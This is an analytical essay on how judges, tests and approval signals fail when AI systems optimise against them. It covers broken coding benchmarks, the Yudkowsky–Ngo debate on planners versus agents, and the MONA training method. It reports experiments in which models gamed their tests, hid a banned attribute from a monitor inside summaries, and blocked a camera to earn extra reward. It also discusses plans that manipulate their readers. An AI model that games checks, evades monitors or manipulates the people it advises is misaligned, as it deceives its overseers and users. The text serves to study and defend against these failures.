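Suppose the expected profits of a large set of café plans follow a bell curve with an average of £10,000 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of £20,000. A judge forecasts each plan's profit. Her errors follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, average zero, and are unrelated to how good the plans are. Her forecasts then have a correlation of about 0.71 with expected profit, far better than the judges managed in Nigeria. When a forecast exceeds £10,000, on average half of the excess reflects the plan's merit and half is error.

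If she picks the best-looking of ten plans, her forecast for it will average about £54,000 and its expected profit about £32,000. If she picks from 1,000 plans, the figures are £102,000 and £56,000. The larger pool gives her a better plan, but she overestimates its profit by about £46,000 instead of £22,000. She could correct her forecasts by halving the amount above £10,000, but the plans would stay in the same order, so she would still choose the same one.

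Choosing from more deliverables can also lead to worse choices if a few bad ones receive very high scores. Suppose one plan in 10,000 contains a false market survey so convincing that the judge ranks the plan above every honest one, although the café would fail. If she chooses from ten plans, there is about a one in a thousand chance that any of them contains such a survey. If she chooses from 100,000, there will probably be about ten such plans, and she will almost certainly choose one of them.

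Bell curves do not include rare errors of this kind. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results. The danger is greater when whoever writes the plans can learn what convinces the judge, which can happen when developers train a model against a judge's score. Convincing false surveys are then no longer rare accidents.

### Software tests

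Software seems easier to check than a business plan, because a judge can run the program. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, made from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source projects. An AI model sees the report or request and the existing code, and has to write a change without seeing the tests. The benchmark uses conformance scoring, with the tests as the specification, so a change passes if the new behaviour works in the tests and nothing that worked before has broken.

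OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidates and removed many with faulty tests or descriptions. It later audited 138 of the 500 that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. That figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately audited problems that its model found hard. But even if every other problem were sound, about a sixth of the benchmark would be faulty.

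In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. A model that fixed the problem completely but chose a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For instance, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that repaired three faults.

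Models can also pass such tests for the wrong reason. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for some of the problems, which suggests that those problems were in their training data. While solving one problem, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had a parameter called `edit_only`. The tests required this parameter, but the description did not explicitly state that requirement.

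OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company withdrew that recommendation after a further audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review using AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 of these, and a separate review by software engineers confirmed 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

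This audit found that some tests again rejected correct work, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose weak coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Its score is therefore an unclear measure of how often it does what the user asked.

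Even correct code may have little effect if nobody finishes or uses the product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, using records of their AI tool use. It compared similar developers to estimate how much each new generation of tools increased commits, or saved changes to code. The cumulative increase was 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% once developers also had interactive coding agents, and 180% with autonomous agents.

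Demirer and colleagues found that the effect was much smaller later in the process. The 180% increase in commits corresponded to a 50% increase in projects and a 30% increase in releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not rise. The researchers attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks, since people still have to do the parts of the work that AI tools cannot easily take over.

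The study measured the amount of code but did not score its quality, so it does not show that the extra code was bad. It does show that one measure of developers' output at a company could improve greatly without a similar increase in what reaches users.

### Asking experts to grade the work

One response to faulty tests is to have people grade the work instead, as OpenAI does in GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. OpenAI said in February 2026 that experts in each field write the tasks privately, which makes models less likely to have seen them in training, and that trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. In GDPval, a deliverable is therefore good if a trained reviewer approves of it, and meeting a fixed list of requirements is not enough.

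A human reviewer can accept a correct solution that the task's author had not thought of, whereas the software tests often rejected such solutions. A reviewer can also notice that a report is technically complete but useless to the client. But the Nigerian judges were trained experts too, and one of their marks was for overall impression. To find out whether GDPval grades predict results better than those marks did, someone would have to give the graded deliverables to clients and track what happened when they used them.

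### Where checks work

Checks work best when they measure the property the user wants. A machine-checked proof is the clearest case, since its correctness is conformity to the checker's rules. If the checker has no bugs, a mathematician can generate a million attempts, and any that pass will be valid. But a large enough search may find an invalid proof that passes by exploiting a bug in the checker.

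Some software can be checked in the same way. A programmer can formally specify that a sorting program must return the same items in ascending order, then prove that it will do this for every possible list. This is more reliable than running the program on a few examples, which might miss a case where it fails.

Other checks depend on a well-understood connection between the deliverable and its effects, as when an engineer calculates the stresses in a bridge design. The checks on business plans and drug candidates predicted results much less well because the connection was weaker or the judges did not understand it well enough.

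## The argument that searching for plans that work is optimizing the world

The judges in Nigeria could not tell which business plans would succeed. Suppose an AI system could, and that a user could give it any goal and get back a plan that would very probably achieve it. Supporters of tool AI hope for something like this. Some researchers argue that such a system would still be dangerous, because a system that chooses documents for their effects is already optimizing the world.

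Their argument has three premises:

- A good plan is one that would bring about its goal if someone followed it.
- For hard goals, the only reliable way to find such plans is to search through possible plans and compare their predicted effects.
- A strong enough search of this kind is dangerous, whoever carries out the plan.

Let Ŵ(x) be the planner's prediction of what will happen if someone follows plan x, and let g score the predicted result, for instance by the café's profit. The planner returns the x that maximises g(Ŵ(x)). An agent choosing its own actions would maximise the same expression, which has no term for who carries out x.

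### A planner for hypothetical situations

Yudkowsky defended this argument in September 2021, in a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, hosted the debate on a chat server, and Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any claim he made there as his main argument, because what he talks about depends on what the other person doubts.

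On 8 September, Ngo asked about a system that writes down plans for people to look at but doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky asked how it would select the plans. In his example, an AI system that designs molecular machines could send a DNA sequence straight to a laboratory, or a person could read the sequence and retype it into an email. He saw no obvious difference in safety between the two.

Ngo pointed out that the part of the brain that handles vision recognises objects without choosing its outputs for their consequences, and asked why a planning system could not select plans in a similar way. He predicted Yudkowsky would reply that a system trained on people's feedback about its plans may learn to write plans that get good feedback instead of good plans.

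Yudkowsky answered that even if the training went perfectly, the system would return plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them. In his view, the task itself is aimed at consequences, whatever kind of machine performs it. He had often asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. Such a machine would be dangerous even without a mind.

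Ngo then described a planner that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan that leads from one to the other. The situation its users describe could be one that does not exist. For example, a café owner could make up a town and ask for a plan that would succeed there. Ngo thought this planner differed from an agent that tries to achieve goals in its actual situation.

Yudkowsky agreed that the idea of such a planner was coherent and that it would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that training would reliably produce it. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for passing on their genes without making them care explicitly about doing so, and a system trained on hypothetical problems might likewise end up caring about more than hypothetical problems. He also warned that a document that would kill its readers or corrupt their minds in the hypothetical situation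 might do the same to the real people reading it.

He then asked what would happen if the users typed in the real situation. He said the planner would become the dangerous system that Ngo had contrasted it with, even though its internals hadn't changed. The danger therefore came from the structure of planning, not from an inner concern with reality.

Soares expected some readers to object that the planner only describes plans that would work, while the agent executes them. Yudkowsky accepted that this difference is real, but said that a single line of code around the planner could turn it into the agent, so the planner probably already has many of the agent's dangerous properties.

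This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a planner is safe because it has no desires. It is less convincing about what happens once the owner has typed in her real town. The planner still gives her a document, which she can show to her accountant or leave in a drawer. The document can do harm only if it contains something she fails to notice or cannot resist, or if someone connects the planner to tools that act on its output. The goal she enters also matters a lot, because aiming for a café that covers its costs gives less reason for extreme measures than aiming for the most profitable café possible.

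Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that the system would not separate the two kinds of work, because persuading someone and choosing a part are both just steps towards the outcome. He added that an AI designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators.

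Ngo also suggested letting the planner output only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky offered the example of a one-line program that prints an instruction to go and save the world, which is perfectly safe but no help. He said that what matters is how hard a system has to work to find the plan, since even a short plan may require a powerful search if people could not have found it themselves.

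### Plans that nobody will want to stop

Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* gives a reason why a plan might influence the people who read it. He imagines a plan that begins by telling people to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could start on this plan at once. A planner that takes people's reactions into account would not propose it, because they would become suspicious after the first two deaths and stop, so the plan would fail. Armstrong argues that such a planner would favour plans he calls seductive, which people never want to stop, or want to stop only when it is too late.

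Suppose we score a café plan by the owner's expected profit once she has the document, and she makes nothing if she ignores it. A frank plan would earn £30,000 if she carried it out, but it lists so many risks that there is only a 40% chance she will. A flattering plan would earn £20,000 if she carried it out, and there is a 90% chance she will. The flattering plan therefore scores £18,000 and the frank one £12,000.

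| Plan | Profit if followed | Chance she follows it | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frank | £30,000 | 40% | £12,000 |
| Flattering | £20,000 | 90% | £18,000 |

The search picks the flattering plan because misleading her raises the score, even though the frank plan is better advice and nobody asked the system to mislead her.

Soares described a more general version of the problem in his notes on the debate. A plan that reliably reaches a distant target has to correct for whatever might knock it off course, including people changing their minds. For example, a café plan could have the owner sign a ten-year lease in the first week, before she has time to reconsider.

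Armstrong noticed that the planner is one of the resources available to its users. Plans that bring users back for more advice, or that give the planner more freedom, will therefore tend to rank highly. He also considered a planner that keeps revising its list of options based on how people will react to it. The only stable list might then have a single option that nobody can refuse.

He argued that people cannot easily fix the planner's summaries by comparing them, because they do not know what the summaries leave out. They could train the planner on toy problems and spot-check the results, but this would not show that it accurately describes plans for the whole future of humanity. He concluded that a tool is slightly safer than an agent.

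Some commenters on his post were more optimistic. One pointed out that taking readers into account could also make plans more reasonable, since a plan to kill everyone is useless if nobody will accept it. Another said that Karnofsky's tool only reports which plans would score well if someone implemented them, and does not try to raise the score by producing a list. Under that rule, the frank café plan wins by £30,000 to £20,000, so a lot depends on whether designers can leave the reader out of the calculation.

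A third commenter thought Karnofsky had imagined a weaker and more transparent system, whose reasoning people could inspect without relying on a summary. Another replied that very few machine-learning methods are that easy to follow, even among those used to filter spam.

### When working is not enough

A plan can achieve its stated goal and still be terrible, just as Geach's good burglar is good only at burglary. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue between its author and the alignment researcher John Wentworth, uses this difference to argue that planners are dangerous. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He argues that most of the workable plans involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people. He reasons that it takes far less information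 to specify a plan that pursues an outcome by whatever means work than to specify everything people value. Someone checking the plans one at a time would have to read a very large number before finding a good one.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* contains a similar thought experiment. Suppose someone picks a plan at random from all those that anyone could write down, knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as running a fast simulation of a human brain. Pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone. On this view, the danger lies in the sequence of actions, whether or not an agent chose it.

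Both thought experiments show that the fact that a plan would work is not enough reason to follow it. They are weaker evidence about the plans a real system would write. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* suggested that the sample should come from simple configurations that do well in training, but was unsure how much this mattered. A planner that learned from thousands of human café plans would at first write plans much like them, and very few of those involve harming the town. If its developers then trained it harder and harder on predicted success, its plans could drift away from the human examples, and the thought experiments would become more relevant.

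Developers could try to prevent this by adding rules about the plan itself. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, give a way to distinguish such rules from goals. It uses mutual information, written MI, which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another. Let a be a system's early actions, s₀ the early states of the world, s the later state and g whether the system achieved its goal. A goal that concerns only outcomes satisfies

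MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number. Once we know how things turned out, knowing what the system did tells us almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. For a constraint on behaviour, let c be whether the system obeyed it:

MI(s; c | a, s₀) ≤ ε

Once we know what the system did and the circumstances at the time, we learn almost nothing more from the later outcome about whether it obeyed a constraint. "The plan contains no false statements" is a constraint, while "the café makes a profit" is a goal. The difference between goals and constraints closely matches that between world-directed and output-directed objectives.

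Barnett and Gillen warn that simple constraints tend to fail when a system searches for ways around them. A planner forbidden to state falsehoods can still mislead the café owner by choosing which facts to mention. The developers could use a stricter rule that checks whether her beliefs became less accurate after she read the plan. But this rule depends on the document's effect on her, so they would be scoring an outcome again to keep the document honest.

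### Search and learned patterns

Barnett and Gillen argue that search is unavoidable for what they call hard tasks, such as curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. People do not know which steps these tasks require, so they can only describe the result they want. New obstacles keep appearing, and the system cannot have memorised an answer to every possible one, so it has to work out strategies as it goes. This also saves computation, since the system only deals with the obstacles it actually meets.

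For the same reason, it is difficult to write down a complete plan for a hard task. Suppose a research project needs 20 successive experiments, each with three possible results. A plan covering every possibility would need 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, final branches. Scientists who wait for each result before deciding what to do next need to make only 20 decisions.

A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* applied this to systems that only give advice. If asked for a full plan for a hard problem, such a system might find nothing or run out of time. It might return a plan that involves running another AI system, which makes decisions as events unfold. Or it might give only one step at a time and need to see each result before giving the next. In the last two cases, people still need to make sure that an ongoing decision-maker is safe, which they can't do by reading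 the original document. The commenter allowed that a cure for cancer might not be this complicated, if enough fast trial and error could find one.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to get a whole research programme from a single deliverable, but it does not apply to every useful document. Barnett and Gillen accept that AI systems can be both safe and economically useful for easier work, such as writing relatively simple code, but doubt that these systems could speed up research dramatically. They calculate that an AI system that made research 30 times faster would be doing about 97% of the work.

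A system might also write good plans from learned patterns, without comparing predicted effects, or its trainers might leave the forecasting to a judge. Yudkowsky thought it plausible, though not certain, that a system could prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising huge numbers of shallow proof patterns and combining them with a deep search. He did not think this would carry over to AI safety research.

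But learned patterns can be aimed at effects too. Yudkowsky gave the example of a cat whose brain changes slightly all over when it fails to catch a mouse. The cat later acts on the adjusted patterns without necessarily searching for a plan. The patterns are all aimed at catching mice because past successes and failures shaped them. He added that any part of the brain that does not change when the cat misses a mouse is not part of the loop.

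Similarly, a café planner rewarded for how much its readers later borrow may write each plan in one pass, with no detectable search, and still have learned whatever wording leads people to borrow. Looking for search inside the system would therefore not reveal that training had aimed it at its readers' behaviour.

### A molecule and a business plan

In his reply to *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo proposed replacing "cure cancer" throughout the dialogue with other tasks, including winning a chess game, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, but it plainly fails for chess. Chess programs search through moves and compare their consequences, and they have beaten grandmasters for decades without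 endangering anyone. Ngo was willing to concede that the argument works for taking over the galaxy. Its defenders therefore need to explain whether it works for curing cancer, and why.

One commenter replied that safety probably depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. For example, proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while founding a company is hard and involves the world at every step. Another thought that any system able to build a successful company against strong competition would be close to realising that it could outwit people in general. Ngo agreed that isolation matters, but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that. Nobody in the exchange gave a way to measure the difficulty.

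Comparing a molecule with a business plan makes the idea of isolation clearer. Suppose a system proposes molecules, and a physics model scores how tightly each would bind to a particular protein. The model represents atoms and forces but not people, so a molecule's effect on chemists cannot raise its score. A stronger search may still find molecules that score well only because of errors in the model, and chemists may waste months on them. A molecule that does bind tightly could also hurt someone who swallows it.

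A business plan's success depends on what people do. A café, for example, earns money only if a lender approves the loan, customers come in and the owner follows the plan. A model that forecasts the café's profit has to forecast what these people will do, and a search that uses the model can find ways to influence them. Some will be ordinary business advice, such as putting the menu in the window. Others might be fake reviews or a loan application that hides last year's losses. Even if designers manage to remove the owner's reaction from the score, a plan can still score higher by deceiving the lender and the customers.

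During the debate, Ngo suggested thinking about such cases by asking how much extra reward a system that designs molecular machines would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at engineering. Modelling humans would add nothing to a reward based on the binding score, but it could add a great deal to one based on the café's profit.

Yudkowsky did not think this settled the matter. He observed that nobody's ancestors had more children because they built nuclear power stations, but selection for making handaxes and outwitting rivals eventually produced people who could build them. Training can likewise produce abilities that it never rewarded. He compared this to building an AI system that drives red cars. It may never drive a blue one, but it easily could because the skills are so similar.

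When asked whether someone could build a system that designs molecular machines without also being superhuman at manipulating people, he said that it might be possible, but that it would not happen by default and he did not know how to do it. He said people might be able to use a successor to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to design molecular machines just as safely if the two problems were of the same kind, but he did not believe they were. He accepted that analysing data from a particle collider that the system neither built nor ran would be structurally safer than doing science in general, which involves planning experiments for their effects.

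A program trained only on protein structures has no knowledge of people to misuse, while a language model trained on millions of conversations has learned a lot about people before anyone asks it for a molecule. Scoring its molecules for binding does not reward the use of that knowledge, but it does not remove the knowledge either, and the model's developers may reward persuasion elsewhere in its training. Yudkowsky's worry about red and blue cars therefore applies more strongly to a general model with a narrow score than to a program whose training data and score are both narrow.

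Keeping people out of the score also has a drawback, because a narrow medical measure can mislead as badly as it did in CAST. A drug developer could instead score something closer to what matters, such as how patients will fare, but the predictions would then have to cover whether patients take their tablets and how doctors choose the dose. Commenters on *Tools versus agents* discussed a similar trade-off for a system that knows only mathematical axioms, a statement to prove and its own code, and that resets after each problem. One thought it would be provably safe. Another replied that its usefulness depended on how much it knew about the outside world, and that it could solve engineering problems if it knew some physics but could become very dangerous if it knew enough about humans.

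### Describing a plan and carrying it out

When a system only describes a plan, a person has to act before anything happens. She can refuse, ask someone else or stop halfway. Armstrong's list of murders shows how valuable this can be, because people would abandon the plan even if its summary had fooled them at first. The protection is weaker if she cannot understand the steps. The person retyping a DNA sequence in Yudkowsky's example carries out the plan by hand but adds no judgment of her own.

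Sometimes the description is itself a program that a computer can run. In the story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the user has built a text-prediction model and believes that its limited abilities make it safe. When the user asks for ways to get more paperclips, the model returns a program, which the user finds fairly easy to follow, and indicates that running it would work better. The story points out that the model only had to recognise that models like itself are good enough to carry out ideas from a list, and needed no hidden motive to write the program. If the user runs it, a system that only produced text will have led to one that acts.

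The story is fiction, so it cannot show how often models would do this. But developers now routinely build the connection themselves. Pan (2026) writes in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, that language models are "increasingly deployed as autonomous agents" that interact with real environments and pursue goals there. These goals, Pan adds, often differ from what the agents' operators intended. The coding agents that Demirer and colleagues studied are a familiar example of such deployment, since they edit files and run commands as well as suggesting changes.

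Yudkowsky's single line of code is therefore a fair description of how people use many of these models. The same model that writes a plan for a café owner to read can start carrying it out if it has access to her email and bank account. Its developers may have trained it only on written plans, with a person reading every one, but with that access it can sign up a supplier before she has read the reasons for choosing one.

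## When the judge supplies the foresight

A system that searches for the plan with the best predicted effects must forecast those effects itself. Designers could instead leave the forecasting to the judge and train the system only to do what she rates highly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this in 2014 under the name "approval-directed agents".

### Doing what the overseer would rate highest

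Christiano described an AI system called Arthur and its human overseer, Hugh. Arthur takes the action that it estimates Hugh would rate highest if he thought about it at length. Hugh should rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences, so his ratings include a forecast. But an action gets no credit for benefits that Hugh fails to foresee. In a chess game, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

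Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do mediocre work and Hugh will probably notice. A system that pursues a slightly wrong goal, however, has a reason to hide the error, because its users would correct it if they noticed.

Hugh still has to choose his rating scale carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 to driving onto a collapsing bridge, the expected rating of driving across falls to about −9 and Arthur turns back. Someone judging café plans would likewise need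 to rate a plan that might lead the owner to lose her home far below one that is merely second best.

A commenter objected that a thorough enough search would find actions whose descriptions brainwash Hugh into approving them. Others replied that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever process generates the actions. This makes the proposal safer, but developers then need a very capable overseer before they can safely use a very capable system.

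### A value function in disguise

Ngo argued in 2020 that basing approval on predicted effects gives up a lot and gains little. He was writing about myopic training in which approval is the only score.

In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total reward a system can expect if it takes a given action in a given situation and acts as well as possible afterwards. Suppose a café planner's judge forecasts so well that her approval of each action equals the Q-function for profit. Myopic training on her approval then favours the same actions as ordinary training on profit. A system that is good at planning for profit will do well under either method, so Ngo saw no reason to expect myopic training to prevent long-term planning.

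He also showed that the conversion works in the other direction. Let M(s,a) be any approval score, s′ the situation that follows action a, and a′ an action available there. Let γ be the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Ordinary training has the same best policy as myopic training on M if its reward is

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′.

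For example, suppose the café system writes a market survey and then a plan. It can write a fair survey or a slanted one, and then a cautious plan or a bold one. The judge dislikes the slanted survey a little, but it misleads her into loving the bold plan. With γ = 1, and nothing to subtract after the final step, the conversion looks like this:

| Choice | Approval | Best approval at the next step | Converted reward |
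|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fair survey | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Slanted survey | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| Cautious plan after fair survey | 7 | – | 7 |
| Bold plan after fair survey | 5 | – | 5 |
| Cautious plan after slanted survey | 5 | – | 5 |
| Bold plan after slanted survey | 10 | – | 10 |

Myopic training on approval favours the fair survey (6 to 4) and then the cautious plan (7 to 5). Ordinary training on the converted rewards favours the same choices, because the fair survey and cautious plan total −1 + 7 = 6, while the slanted survey and bold plan total −6 + 10 = 4.

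If the developers used ordinary training on the approval scores themselves, the slanted survey and bold plan would win by 14 to 13. The converted reward prevents this by subtracting the advantage that each survey gives to the next step. Ngo's equivalence is therefore correct, but a developer who has the approval scores gains nothing from converting them. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made this point in the comments. The approval scores already identify which action deserves the credit, and a system trained on the converted reward has to work that out again.

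Ngo's more practical complaint was that judging actions in advance is hard. People can judge a speech better after seeing how the audience reacts, and a start-up idea better after someone has tried it. The programmers of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, only had to tell it who had won. Ngo thought the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move.

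The judge could wait to see how everything turns out and then rate each action separately. Ngo found this idea interesting but thought it made the judge easier to manipulate. If a series of actions misleads the judge about the final result, the judge will approve of every action in the series.

Ngo argued that forecasting can expose the judge to the same problem. Suppose a system writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the whole book includes propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the first paragraph, the judge imagines how the book will continue. If she imagines it in enough detail, the propaganda may influence her before the system has written it. If she can't, Ngo doubted that she could train the system for demanding work such as building a rocket, where she has to know months ahead which bolts the rocket will need.

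Ngo noted that his arguments apply less to systems that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. A café plan is a document too, but a judge who wants a working café has to predict what customers will do, so Ngo's complaint that forecasting is difficult still applies.

### Berries and small mistakes

Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce a system that thinks only about the short term. He defended it instead by arguing that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval probably won't.

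Ngo gives the example of a system that collects berries. If the system is rewarded for the number of berries it collects, almost any way of gaining power or resources will help it get more. Suppose instead that a supervisor approves of actions to the extent that she expects them to lead to more berries. If her forecasts are right, she will approve of gaining power and resources for the same reason. Ngo concluded that approval looks safe only when the supervisor ignores which actions lead to which results, and that such approval cannot train a useful system.

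Shah replied that a supervisor who saw the system trying to take over the world for the sake of berries would disapprove, and the system would stop. He mentioned a well-known system that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to drive in circles because this earned more points. A person rating each action would not have approved of driving in circles.

Ngo answered that a supervisor who notices bad behaviour can also punish it through the reward. He didn't think an error that affects few situations is necessarily small, because a small flaw in how a supervisor forms her judgments can distort many of them.

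Shah and Ngo disagreed mainly about whether people can give useful approval without estimating consequences. Shah thought they often could, since people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb. Most people reject killing one person to use their organs to save five, and he doubted that they decide this by adding up the outcomes. He also expected future overseers to have AI help that would keep them ahead of the systems they train. Ngo thought that when a system finds strategies new to its supervisor, the supervisor will have to predict their consequences.

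For the café plan, both are partly right. An owner can reject fake reviews without estimating their effect on profit. But neither of two streets is wrong in itself, so choosing between them requires estimating which would bring in more customers.

### What MONA changes

Shah later became the senior author of the MONA paper, in which Farquhar and colleagues turned these ideas into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In situation sᵢ, MONA favours the action aᵢ that maximises

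rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the judge's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Developers can put a lot of effort into this estimate, even commissioning a research project to produce it, but it should not depend on observing what the action led to.

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the change with a diagram whose arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. A system has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. In ordinary training, one such path runs from the café survey through the plan to the plan's score, and MONA removes that path.

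Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper states this generally. When a MONA agent takes action aᵢ, it has an incentive to control the current state sᵢ and the current rewards rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ, but no later state or reward. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control later states and rewards.

The agent still has an incentive to control the current approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The café system, for example, could gain by making its market survey look more useful than it is.

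The theorem is about incentives, so it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A system may acquire bad habits from other training, or a step that looks good now may happen to make a later hack possible. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a longer horizon does not always lead to a higher total reward. Co-author David Lindner gave an example like this one when he discussed MONA on the AXRP podcast. One path has rewards of +1, −10 and +100, and another has −1, +10 and −100. A system that looks one step ahead takes the better path by luck, but looking two steps ahead leads it to the worse path, and looking three steps ahead leads it back to the better one. Lindner said the team had not found assumptions it was happy with that would give strong guarantees.

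### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, giving both methods the same supervision. They designed each setting so that a system could get a high score by doing something undesirable over several steps.

In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests, which another model rated for correctness. Then it wrote a program, which it had to run against those tests. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer because it was already so good at such problems that training would otherwise have improved it little.

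Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a number-sorting problem, all ten tests used the same already sorted list, so a program that returned the list unchanged passed. The model's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

Filan wondered why the MONA model did not also write trivial tests, since they would be correct too. Lindner thought the main reason was that the rating model, though told to rate correctness, also gave slightly higher ratings to thorough tests. The team had not tried a rater that scored only correctness. So the result depends partly on a judge who mildly prefers good work, even if she cannot say exactly what is wrong with bad work.

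The second setting used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it. The model then decided whether to accept the application, seeing only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

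Under ordinary training, the model exceeded this limit while the monitor penalised almost nothing. Changing only the nationality in each application sharply reduced the model's performance, which showed that nationality was influencing the decisions through the summaries. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

MONA did well here even though nothing in the first step rewarded the model for including useful information. Lindner told Filan that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat whatever seemed relevant. He agreed that performance would probably drop with long applications and short summaries. Developers would then need to add approval for useful summaries, which requires a judge who can recognise them.

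The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a simple game on a four-by-four grid. The researchers wanted the agent to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Because each box earned a point, the agent could score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

The researchers based approval on the reward that a well-behaved player, who pushes in only one box, could expect from each position. Such a player would not push in a second box after blocking the camera, so blocking it earned no extra approval. The agent behaved as intended when it looked only one step ahead, but learned to block the camera when it looked far enough ahead. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent sometimes had to look further ahead to do the task well, but they could still find a horizon at which it did the task well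 without hacking. Lindner considered random errors fairly harmless and was more concerned about a judge who consistently favours actions that prepare for a hack.

MONA also corrected an agent that had already learned to block the camera every time, so a failure to discover the trick cannot explain that agent's good behaviour.

The results match the theory, but the researchers built the temptations into the tasks, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. They also tried repeated auctions, where they expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to collude. The bidders found ways to collude but never did so consistently, so the researchers could not use the auctions to test whether MONA prevents collusion.

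### When approval comes from a simulated reader

In another experiment with the loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the source of the approval. They gave each summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer changes, and had it accept or reject the application. They used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary.

This seems a sensible way to test whether a summary is useful, and training was still completely myopic. Because a different model makes the decision, this also rules out co-operation between the model's first step and its own later decisions.

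The hacking still came back. The model quickly learned to word its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions depended on nationality, even though the summaries did not mention it. Changing only the nationality in an application again changed how well the decisions scored. This did not happen when a language model rated the summaries directly.

The frozen model's reaction was now part of the summary's immediate score. In the diagram behind Theorem 3.1, this creates a path from the summary, through a simulated decision, to the approval counted in training. Myopic training can't remove the simulated decision's effect because the approval already includes it.

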